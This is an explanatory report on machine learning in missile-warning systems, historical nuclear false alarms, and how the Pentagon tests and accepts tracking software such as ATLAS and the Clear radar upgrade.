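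Northrop Grumman has been developing False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, which compares dozens of a track's features, such as speed and altitude, with those of past tracks. In a proof-of-concept study with over 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones without losing a real event. Northrop Grumman's own web page, *Ground Systems*, gives a reduction of 70%. An 80% reduction would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real event, but a crew would review roughly 1,300 events a month instead of 6,500.

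The study provides limited evidence that the software does not lose real events. If the study had the same mix of events as daily operations, only about 83 were real. Losing none of 83 is consistent with a true loss rate of up to 3.5%, or about two real events a year. The developers may have included a larger share of real events, which would make the result stronger. In either case, the result applies only to the kinds of event in the archive.

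A missile with unfamiliar motion could look more like a false track than like any past launch. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, said in Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) that the company has to add new weapons to the training scenarios so that the system "knows about it". The company can do this only after somebody has noticed the new weapon.

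It therefore matters a lot what the software does with a track it judges false. Stengel said that the software would still show it to the operator, who would decide. Sodders wrote that the aim was to reduce the number of false events presented to operators. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Operators who see every track can still notice a new missile, but the software saves them less work. If the software hides 80% of false tracks, it may hide the new missile too. It could instead move doubtful tracks to the bottom of the list, which would save time and keep them visible.

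The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation) still described the software's benefits as conditional on success.

### How much more machine learning to use

Agahi makes a reasonable case for more automation. Software could combine data from several sources faster than people can during a crisis. It could also spot faulty equipment, which has caused several nuclear false alarms.

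Finding faults is probably the safer use. Sensors produce data about their own condition all day, so the software has plenty of examples of normal behaviour, and engineers can often check a suspected fault before anyone acts on it. The Aerospace Corporation and Google are working on a proof of concept that looks for unusual patterns in satellite telemetry and links them to recent events on board, according to Military Aerospace's *Aerospace, Google apply AI to satellite anomaly detection for LEO constellations*. The project monitors satellite health, not missile warnings. Some checks would need no machine learning. In June 1980, an ordinary program could have compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data and found that the missiles they reported did not appear in that data.

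Training software to recognise an attack is much harder because nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Developers have to use data from test launches, regional wars and simulations instead. Agahi adds that deciding whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. A classifier trained on peacetime launches could be very accurate for years and then give a wrong answer with high confidence on the first day of a war, when launches no longer resemble its training data.

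The Pentagon is nonetheless looking for software that does more of this work. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for a system called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system should combine radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds, preferably two. According to the request, existing tools have trouble separating objects that are close together, following emerging threats and keeping threat models current. The unit also asked for "confidence-scored alerts" that could go to an analyst or feed an automated process.

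A softmax probability is a confidence score, so a system that gave the new missile 94% would meet that description. A company could also show better accuracy than existing tools by testing only on familiar threats. The buyers would learn more if they asked for each alert to include both how much better the object fits the best-matching type than the other types, and how well it fits that type compared with past examples. The first figure would be the same for both objects in the softmax example, so an automated process that used only that figure would treat them alike. The second would be high for the familiar missile and low for the new one, if the software had learned suitable features.

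## When have warning systems reported attacks that were not happening?

Missile-warning crews were getting wrong answers with high confidence long before anyone asked for alerts with confidence scores. Public accounts describe seven serious false alarms between 1960 and 1995. In five of them, a sensor detected a real object or event that software or people took for a possible attack. In the other two, the sensors detected nothing unusual, but false data inside the computer system made missiles appear on the screens.

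### The Moon over Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the Moon rose in front of a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Strong echoes from the Moon appeared on the screens as targets. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a warning went to NORAD in Colorado Springs, and airbases waited for orders with their bombers on the runways.

The Moon can look like a much closer object to a radar, because radars measure distance by timing echoes. In an invented example, a radar sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds, long enough for an echo to return from 6,000 km away. The Moon is 385,000 km away, so its echo takes 2.57 seconds, and by then the radar has sent 64 more pulses. If the software matches each echo to the latest pulse, it places the Moon 1,000 km away.

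Accounts disagree about what the software at Thule concluded. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. According to a military-history wiki on Fandom, the computer never predicted an impact, and the large amount of data caused the concern. Neither source is a first-hand record, so the 99.9% figure may be unreliable.

Staff soon realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In a widely repeated story, a NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader was and learned that he was in New York, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely. Engineers later modified the radar equipment.

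### Mount Hebo, October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left.

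The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. He decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Odom also mentioned a similar case from a few weeks earlier, when another radar reported a track with high confidence. That radar was accurately tracking an object that was falling out of orbit. A crew can be very confident that a radar is working and tracking something real without having much evidence that the object is a missile.

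Earlier findings cast some doubt on Hart and Goldwater's explanation that a falling rocket body caused the alarm. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators had found no malfunction. They had considered a falling Soviet object, but further work had made that seem less likely, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Odom thought the cause might never be known. A year later, Hart and Goldwater named the rocket body as the cause without saying what had changed. Investigators may have found new evidence or settled on the most likely explanation.

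The Air Force later replaced the old radar with a Pave Paws radar in California. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) warned that false launch reports could still happen because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

### A training launch, March 1980

On 15 March 1980 (still the evening of the 14th in Washington), the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Hart and Goldwater count four missiles, while Odom (1980) mentions two in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The warning system correctly identified them as missiles, but it was hard to work out where they were going.

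Early in a flight, software can only calculate the area where a missile might land, which GAO calls a threat fan. One missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A fan can be this large because a missile's range depends heavily on its speed when the motor stops. At 3 km a second, a missile can travel at most about 1,000 km, and at 6 km a second about 5,300 km. A missile accelerating at 50 m/s² goes from the lower speed to the higher one in a minute, so the software has to allow for both until the motor stops.

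Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. Five minutes after senior officers joined the call, the data showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the call but were prudent to make it. Neither he nor Hart and Goldwater mention a fix, and it is hard to see what one would have been, since more data narrowed the fan as the designers intended.

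### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. They later reported four more. The data came from Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the warnings false.

Oko's designers had tried to prevent clouds from causing false alarms. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites looked at the American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would appear at the edge of the Earth against black space. At that angle, light reflected from clouds passes through a lot of atmosphere, which weakens it. On this night, a rare alignment of the Sun, high clouds and a satellite let through enough light for the software to classify the reflections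 as missiles.

Petrov later said he made his decision because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing.

The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. The National Security Archive puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes for American satellites and about 15 minutes for the long-range radars. If Soviet times were similar, the radars would have detected nothing for at least the first ten minutes after the satellite alert, even in a real attack. The small number of missiles reported was better evidence, but it depended on the Americans attacking as Petrov expected, and it would not have helped him recognize a false alarm that showed hundreds of missiles.

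Soviet engineers later corrected the error by checking Oko's data against data from a geostationary satellite. That satellite had a different position, so the same clouds would be unlikely to reflect sunlight into both it and an Oko satellite at once.

Petrov's role is disputed. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that only his doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. This is probably too strong. Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, and the leadership would still have had to order a launch, perhaps after the radars had detected no missiles. Accounts also differ on whether he reported the alarm to his superiors at the time.

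There was still a real danger of war. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, said that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, deeply distrusted the Americans and that Soviet leaders might have decided to attack first. A declassified American report quoted by The World concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger" that year. By judging the warning false, Petrov ruled out one way a war might have started, but nobody can say how likely a war was to start that way.

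### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising off northern Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its flight resembled that of a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

Russia's satellites gave its leaders some reassurance by showing that no attack was under way from the American missile fields, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). The satellites could not identify the rocket itself, because they watched the United States and not the Norwegian Sea. Their view of the missile fields was still useful, because a submarine attack would probably have been only part of a larger one. The rocket's path also soon showed that it was not heading for Russia. By 2000 most of the satellites had failed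 or reached the end of their lives, which left large gaps in coverage every day, so a similar rocket might have caused more worry then.

The usual account is that this was the only time a Russian president has activated his nuclear briefcase, the device for authorising a launch. That account relies heavily on Boris Yeltsin's statement the next day that he had used his. Sceptics doubt that the alarm came near a launch decision, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated for political effect. It is well established that the radar crew mistook a harmless rocket for a possible missile, but it is much less clear how seriously the leadership took the report. After the incident, officials revised the procedures for passing on launch notices.

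### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, earlier false warnings had looked odd, but this one had all the signs of an attempt to destroy America's command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked realistic because it was a test scenario written to resemble a real attack.

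Sensor data showed that the warning was false. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a report to Carter from the defence secretary, Harold Brown. According to the report, the display showed over 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, although both were working. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, so their staff noticed the contradictions within a minute. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

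By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, though he had reason to reassure the president. The Union may have mixed in details from June 1980, when bomber crews did go to their planes.

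According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software on its new computers when a simulated attack somehow moved onto the live display. In the popular version, a technician loaded the wrong tape. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that testers had not been able to reproduce the exact failure and that he did not know whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

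Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials refused for lack of funds. Afterward, the Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and the Air Force built an off-site test facility.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 am on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screens cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too.

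NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check the lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. A faulty chip changed some of these zeros to 2s at random, so the posts did not all receive the same numbers. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD timeline from the National Security Archive, mentions sudden counts such as 200 and 2,000 missiles.

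According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts realised within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had not detected any missiles.
- The displays did not follow any logical pattern or sequence that a missile launch would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving significantly different data.

Only the first of these would have helped in November, because the simulated attack followed a logical pattern and appeared on the screens at all three posts at once. The crews in June 1980 were lucky that the false data they saw were so random.

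Three days later, NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC's screens again showed an attack. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. This time the duty officers resolved the matter without a threat assessment conference, the call that brings in senior officers, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

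According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the chip cost 46 cents and wore out. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again. Even if the chip was to blame, the system's design had made the failure much worse. The test message looked like an attack warning, no program checked outgoing messages against the data that went into them, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending.

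NORAD fixed all three problems by replacing the test message with one about the state of the communications system, adding programs to check outgoing messages, and installing a screen that showed what the other posts were receiving. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. It now told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors.

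These fixes dealt with one cause of false data. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had addressed the problems that caused the false reports, but that "the false events have not stopped".

### Who got the call at 3 am?

One of the best-known stories from these years is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was about to call the president when Odom called again to say other warning systems showed no launches.

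The National Security Archive and Gates both date the call to November 1979, but *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of night fits June, when the first false display appeared at 2:26 am. The chip that failed in June wrote 2s over zeros, so it could have produced the number 2,200 but not 250. Gates also blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. He heard the story from Brzezinski, and one of them may have combined the two events. The story is therefore better evidence of how such a call felt than of how far either alarm escalated.

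### When a second sensor helps

False data are fairly easy to expose if people can check them against the sensors. A faulty chip that causes a computer to report 200 missiles does not also cause a radar to detect them. In both November and June, the command posts had doubts within minutes because some of them received data directly from the sensors. If all their data had come through NORAD's computers, they would have had much less evidence that the warnings were false.

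A warning is harder to check when the object is real. A heat sensor and a radar would both have correctly detected the Norwegian rocket or the Soviet missiles of March 1980, but people still needed to know where the rockets were going and whether they were part of an attack.

A second sensor of a different kind can still show that some real events are not attacks. Sunlight on clouds, for example, gives no radar echo. At Mount Hebo, however, the duty officer was waiting for another radar, which could also have detected a rocket body if it had been in view. That detection might have worried him more, although it would not have been better evidence of an attack.

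An invented example shows how misleading such a confirmation could be. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times as likely to be false as real on an ordinary day, but only 10 times as likely in a crisis. As in the earlier example of dual phenomenology, the second sensor confirms 95 of every 100 real launches and 1 of every 100 false alarms.

| What the second sensor detects | Odds on an ordinary day | Odds in a crisis |
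|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 20,000 to 1 that the warning is false | about 200 to 1 that it is false |
| An object, if the crew relies on the usual 1 in 100 | about 11 to 1 that it is false | about 9.5 to 1 that it is real |
| An object, if it is a kind that both sensors detect as easily as a missile | 1,000 to 1 that it is false | 10 to 1 that it is false |

A crew would get the middle row by calculating from its past false alarms, most of which appeared on only one sensor. The last row is correct for something like the research rocket, because the second sensor was certain to detect it too, so that detection adds no information. In a crisis, a crew that used the middle row for such an object would believe an attack was very likely when the odds were still 10 to 1 against.

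Several of these alarms ended when the predicted impact did not come, as at Mount Hebo, or when the rockets' paths became clear, as in March 1980 and January 1995. None of the accounts describes the software reporting an object that it could not characterise. It showed missiles or a possible impact, and people had to question the warnings themselves.

### How close these alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They thought starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. Sending them to attack would have taken many more steps, all overseen by senior leaders. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final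 stage, which would have included the president.

Other officials were less comfortable. In 1981 GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither explained exactly what would have happened next. Brown had found the response to the November alarm reassuring overall, but after the alarms of May and June 1980 he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. (The May alarm was a smaller version of the one on 3 June.)

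Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed. He thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying, and he was disturbed by American complacency about false alerts.

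Shulman had the better argument, because a false alarm in one country can cause real activity that the other can detect. SAC's bombers had their engines running because its screens showed missiles that did not exist. When journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert, a US official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

Later critics have mostly asked what would have happened in worse circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have gone further in their response if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed. Former defence secretary William Perry has asked what would have happened if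 the glitches had come during the Cuban missile crisis.

Wright writes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If the tests were spread evenly, the chance of one starting during any particular ten minutes was about 1 in 1,000. A test was therefore unlikely to coincide with any single false alarm, but the chance of a coincidence grew with the number of false alarms. A false alarm during a crisis is the greater worry, because a crisis can last for weeks and makes an attack more plausible to everyone who sees the warning.

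The danger also depends on how the president would have responded to a warning that looked real. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was under way. Earlier plans had relied on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. A commentary on Warrior Maven, a defence website, disputes Perry's warnings and cites a White House official who said in 1999 that the United States had never had a strategy of launching on warning. Both accounts can be true, because a country can have the option of launching quickly without planning to rely on it. But having the option makes a false alarm dangerous, because a president could choose it within minutes.

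Hart and Goldwater were probably right about June 1980. The officers involved did not believe the data for long, and nobody prepared to order an attack. This is much weaker evidence of how the same officers would have behaved in a crisis, or with false data as convincing as the data from November 1979. None of the American alarms came during an immediate military confrontation, so they are not proof that the outcome would have been the same in one, although Sagan and Perry cannot show that it would have been worse.

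Hart and Goldwater also worried about whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first, but they left the question open. They found "an air of confusion" in the command posts in June 1980, even after everyone had agreed that the data were false.

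## How is new tracking and warning software tested before people rely on it?

After a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens in November 1979, the Air Force built a test facility away from the command post so that engineers could run such simulations without a duty officer seeing them. But engineers have to keep the separate test computers closely matched to the live ones, or the test results won't apply to the system in use. The Space Force ran into this problem 45 years later with ATLAS, its new software for tracking satellites.

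New software now normally goes through several stages of testing between the first written requirement and a commander's decision to accept it for use. The stages often overlap, and each can expose different faults in how the software handles an unfamiliar object. Much of the public evidence comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, whose office reviews test plans and publishes an annual report.

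### Requirements and developer tests

Requirements define what the software must do and how well. If they cover only familiar objects, the software can pass every later test and still fail on an unfamiliar object. Testers working from Patriot's original design, for example, would have had no reason to include a Scud or a 100-hour run.

The wording of a requirement can also favour software that never reports an object as unknown. In an invented example, a satellite tracker must handle 99% of tracks correctly. Testers run two programs on 10,000 tracks, 50 of which come from objects missing from the catalogue. One program always picks the nearest catalogued object, while the other reports poor matches as uncorrelated.

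| Program | Known objects matched correctly, of 9,950 | New objects reported as uncorrelated, of 50 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the nearest | 9,950 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Reports poor matches | 9,870 | 45 | 99.2% |

Both programs pass, and the one that finds no new objects scores higher. That program would fail if the test also required it to report at least 90% of new objects as uncorrelated.

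The public list of what ATLAS must do contains no such figure, though the detailed requirements may well set a standard for new objects. Airforce Technology's *USSF accepts L3Harris' ATLAS System for operations* lists the system's "minimum viable capabilities", the least it must do to be useful, which include calculating orbits, processing events and managing close approaches between satellites. The first capability due for delivery was matching observations to objects, which determines whether a track is uncorrelated.

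Developers then test the software on inputs for which they know the right answer. For ATLAS, analysts checked that its calculations met the old system's minimum standard of accuracy, according to *Space Command and Control System (Space C2)*, DOT&E's entry for the year to September 2024. These tests are good at finding arithmetic errors, such as the drift in Patriot's clock, which a 100-hour run would probably have exposed.

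Developers can also test how the software handles unfamiliar objects. For example, they can delete 100 satellites from a test catalogue, replay real observations of them, and count how many the software reports as uncorrelated. But the deleted satellites still move and reflect radar like ordinary ones, so this test is much easier than handling a new kind of object.

Developer tests are weakest at showing how software will work with equipment that other people built. The Space Force formally accepted new control software for the GPS satellites from the contractor Raytheon in July 2025, after several years of factory testing. When it then tested the software with the rest of the GPS network, it found extensive problems. It has since ended the project, which had cost about $6.27 billion by January 2026, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System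 Next Generation Operational Control*.

### Simulation checked against real data

Simulation lets testers present the software with objects they cannot launch. Before relying on a simulated missile or radar, they are supposed to validate it by comparing its output with real measurements. An official then accredits it, which means judging it good enough for a particular purpose.

Testers most need good models of new missiles, but these are the missiles for which they have the fewest measurements. DOT&E has warned since 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the United States develops test targets and detailed models to represent them, and it repeats the warning in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers the year to September 2025. Accreditation of models has sped up, but significant gaps remain. For example, the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops most American missile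 defences, has no accredited model of Patriot for its system-wide tests, and nobody has validated the models of the debris left after an interception.

Debris matters to classification because a radar may have to pick out a second warhead among the fragments of the first. If the simulated debris looks tidier than real debris, the software will seem better at this than it is.

MDA had also been developing a digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system, from sensors to interceptors, but it withdrew the funding in the year to September 2024 and did not restore it the next year. DOT&E considers a full assessment impossible without such a simulation. Other projects are also short of models. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that recent tests of electronic-warfare equipment for ships had only two threat models that American intelligence agencies had validated.

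DOT&E recommends the parametric target as one remedy. This is a simulated missile whose features testers can vary across a range. The following results show the advantage when testers try dimmer missiles on the invented heat sensor, whose alert threshold is 14.

| Average brightness of the simulated missile | Launches missed, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 18 (familiar type) | 2 |
| 16 | 16 |
| 14 | 50 |
| 12 | 84 |

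From these results, the supervisor can learn before a crisis that the system will miss about half the launches of a missile whose exhaust brightness averages 14. A test with one or two known missiles would not reveal that. But the method covers only the features that testers think to vary. Varying brightness will not show how the system handles a missile that differs in some other way, such as burning in short pulses.

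### Real hardware and live flights

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real processors and software to a computer that generates the signals a sensor would send. MDA ran five such tests in the year to September 2025. These tests can reveal faults that appear only when real equipment has to process data in real time. For example, a processor may fall behind when a manoeuvring object repeatedly breaks its track and the software has to start new ones.

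These tests also let testers follow a report of an unknown object through the whole chain. A radar's software may correctly indicate that it can't characterise an object, but the next computer may drop the report or convert the object into a known type. The missing identification messages aboard the USS Gettysburg show how much damage a fault between two working parts can do.

Simulated signals can overload the test equipment. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) writes that the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) has sometimes struggled to simulate complex threats in real time. MDA found many integration problems early by rehearsing before its latest series of ground tests.

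Live flight tests include physical effects that programmers did not think to simulate. In March 2025, MDA and the Navy used the Aegis combat system to detect and follow a manoeuvring hypersonic target and to simulate shooting it down. DOT&E notes that MDA had not flown a hypersonic target in a flight mission before that year. In June, a new radar in Alaska followed a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed on the data for another simulated interception.

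Testers usually know what the target in a flight test will be, because someone had to design it and get permission to launch it. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) says the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) often designs flights to demonstrate a particular new capability instead of reproducing realistic combat. Flights have also used a limited variety of decoys and jamming. A successful flight is therefore good evidence that the software can handle that target, and it provides measurements for checking the models. It is much weaker evidence that the software can handle a missile with a different shape or tactics.

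Flight tests also need long stretches of empty ocean and ships to record the results. In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) rejected version 26.1 of the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan because the agency lacked the resources for future flights. The agency has since received $530 million towards replacing its two ageing instrumentation ships, which resolved one of the major reasons for the rejection. However, it doesn't expect the new ships to be fully operational until fiscal years 2030 and 2031.

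MDA also learns from combat, where it does not choose the targets. American systems tracked and engaged Iranian and Houthi missiles fired at Israel, and the agency used the results to improve software and identify features to add to its tests. DOT&E calls this analysis highly valuable. It cannot do the same for Patriot in Ukraine because it lacks access to the Army's data.

### The classification upgrade at Clear

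From April to May 2025, the Space Force's training and readiness command tested an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification on the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska. The upgrade appears from its name to be software for telling objects apart, which is difficult for these low-frequency radars. The testers used modelling and simulation to assess whether the upgraded radar was effective, reliable enough to use, and able to survive an attack. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test.

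DOT&E lists the test but gives no result. It planned to include more information about missile defence in a classified assessment in February 2026, so the public cannot tell whether the upgrade works.

Simulation was a reasonable choice because testers cannot arrange for a range of foreign missiles to fly past Alaska. But the result depends heavily on which objects were simulated. If the developers had used all of those types to build the classifier, a high score would be little evidence that it can handle new ones. It would be more useful to know how often the software confidently mislabeled a new type and how often it reported the object as unknown. DOT&E does not say whether the test measured either.

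### Operational test, trial and acceptance

In an operational test, the crew who will use the software do their normal work with it under realistic conditions. DOT&E judges whether the crew can accomplish their mission, whether the system is reliable and usable, and whether it can survive attack, including a cyberattack. This is the first stage of testing that can show whether a crew notices when the software reports an unfamiliar object as unknown, and whether they have time to respond. The testers have to include such an object without warning the crew, or they will measure only how people handle an event they expect.

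The Survivable Endurable Evolution station, a new ground station for missile warning, went through these steps in the usual order. It can move by road and processes data from the infrared warning satellites and from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the Space Force finished the operational test in December 2024, DOT&E issued its assessment in March 2025, and the Space Force accepted the station in April. The commander who accepted it could therefore take DOT&E's independent assessment into account. That assessment is classified.

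Before accepting a new system, operators may also run it beside the old one for a trial period. This is particularly useful for satellite tracking because new objects appear every day. Analysts can investigate when the two systems disagree about a track, but if both mistake a new satellite for the same known one, the comparison counts as agreement and nobody looks further. A trial can show that the new software handles unfamiliar objects no worse than the old, though it tends to hide any weakness they share.

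Acceptance is a commander's decision that the system is good enough to use. A commander can accept a system that has not passed every test, as happened with ATLAS.

### ATLAS and SPADOC

The American satellite catalogue depended for decades on a 1980s computer system called the Space Defense Operations Center (SPADOC). The Air Force began a replacement in 2009 and cancelled it in 2018 after spending nearly $1 billion. It started ATLAS the same year and planned to have it working in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force declares ATLAS space domain awareness software 'operational'* (2025). By 2023, the Air Force's head of space acquisition had named ATLAS one of the Space Force's three most troubled projects.

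The project held a combined test every quarter, meant to serve both developers and operational testers. None of the four tests in the year to September 2024 produced usable operational data. DOT&E blamed late software, too few trained operators and test environments that did not represent real operations. The tests did help developers make the software more stable.

The next year's test produced the project's first operational data that DOT&E could use. Trained operators from Mission Delta 2, the unit responsible for the catalogue, used a fixed version of the software and reported how heavy their workload was. But the Space Force had reduced the test's scope because none of the capabilities was fully developed, and the test did not achieve all its objectives. DOT&E concluded that ATLAS "as tested" lacked the minimum capability needed to retire SPADOC, and found deficiencies typical of immature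 software. It also judged that the wider project was making progress.

The Space Force then upgraded ATLAS and began a trial in August 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long-Delayed Space C2 System Ready for Operations*, the trial compared its performance with the old system's. Space Operations Command accepted ATLAS for use in late September. U.S. Space Force (2025) attributed the decision to a "comprehensive assessment", and an officer called it a "revolutionary leap forward". DOT&E's less favorable account appeared in March 2026.

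Both judgements can be right because they concern different versions of the software and different questions. DOT&E assessed whether the version in the earlier test could take over enough of SPADOC's work for the old system to be switched off. The Space Force was deciding whether an upgraded version was good enough to use. New software can be better for everyday use and still lack a few of the older system's functions.

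Shannon Pallone, the official in charge of the project, told Breaking Defense that the accepted version had the key capabilities needed to stop relying on SPADOC. But DOT&E's report, published almost six months after acceptance, says that the Space Force was still not ready to retire SPADOC. The upgrades may have left gaps, or the Space Force may have wanted to keep a fallback. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues* reports that an official would not tell the magazine which requirements ATLAS had yet to meet.

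The length of the trial is also unclear. Breaking Defense describes it as nearly a year long, but by DOT&E's dates it lasted less than two months. The longer figure may include earlier use by the operators. The difference matters because a two-month trial could easily miss rare events such as satellite break-ups.

Unlike the missile-warning ground station, ATLAS entered service before DOT&E had finished its assessment. The office planned its classified report for the last three months of 2025. When the Space Force made its decision, it had the test data but presumably not DOT&E's final view. It was also under some pressure, because Congress had required a decision on whether to continue the project, and the trial was supposed to inform that decision.

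Cybersecurity testing was also incomplete. A test in May 2024 found vulnerabilities that DOT&E said the Space Force should fix before putting ATLAS into use. DOT&E then found the draft plan for a simulated attack inadequate. The project ran an assessment based on that unapproved plan instead of submitting a new one. An attacker who broke into a satellite catalogue might be able to add false objects or hide real ones.

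Ayre reports that operators used ATLAS to process more than 120 launches and catalogue more than 1,883 objects in about the first six months after acceptance. In *Maj. Gen. Purdy highlights Space Force’s acquisition transformation successes*, Krasnow gives later totals of 170 launches, 2,800 objects and two break-ups by April 2026. These figures are decent evidence that ATLAS can handle the workload, but they do not show how often it matched a track to the wrong satellite or how long analysts took to identify new objects.

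In March 2026, a Space Force spokesperson said that SPADOC was no longer in operational use and that a plan to retire it was "in the works", according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force anticipates first Kronos C2 contracts in April* (2026). Another official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Space Force intended to retire SPADOC during 2026. In July, L3Harris, the contractor, wrote in *Atlas System Evolution* (2026) that ATLAS had replaced SPADOC. By early December, the Space Force seems not to have publicly announced that it had switched SPADOC off, and there seems to be no published operational test showing that ATLAS now has everything DOT&E found missing.

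### A smaller test office and faster software

In May 2025, while the Space Force was preparing ATLAS for acceptance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant. Two months later, the office stopped overseeing some projects. It gave reasons for many of these decisions, such as completed tests or stable designs.

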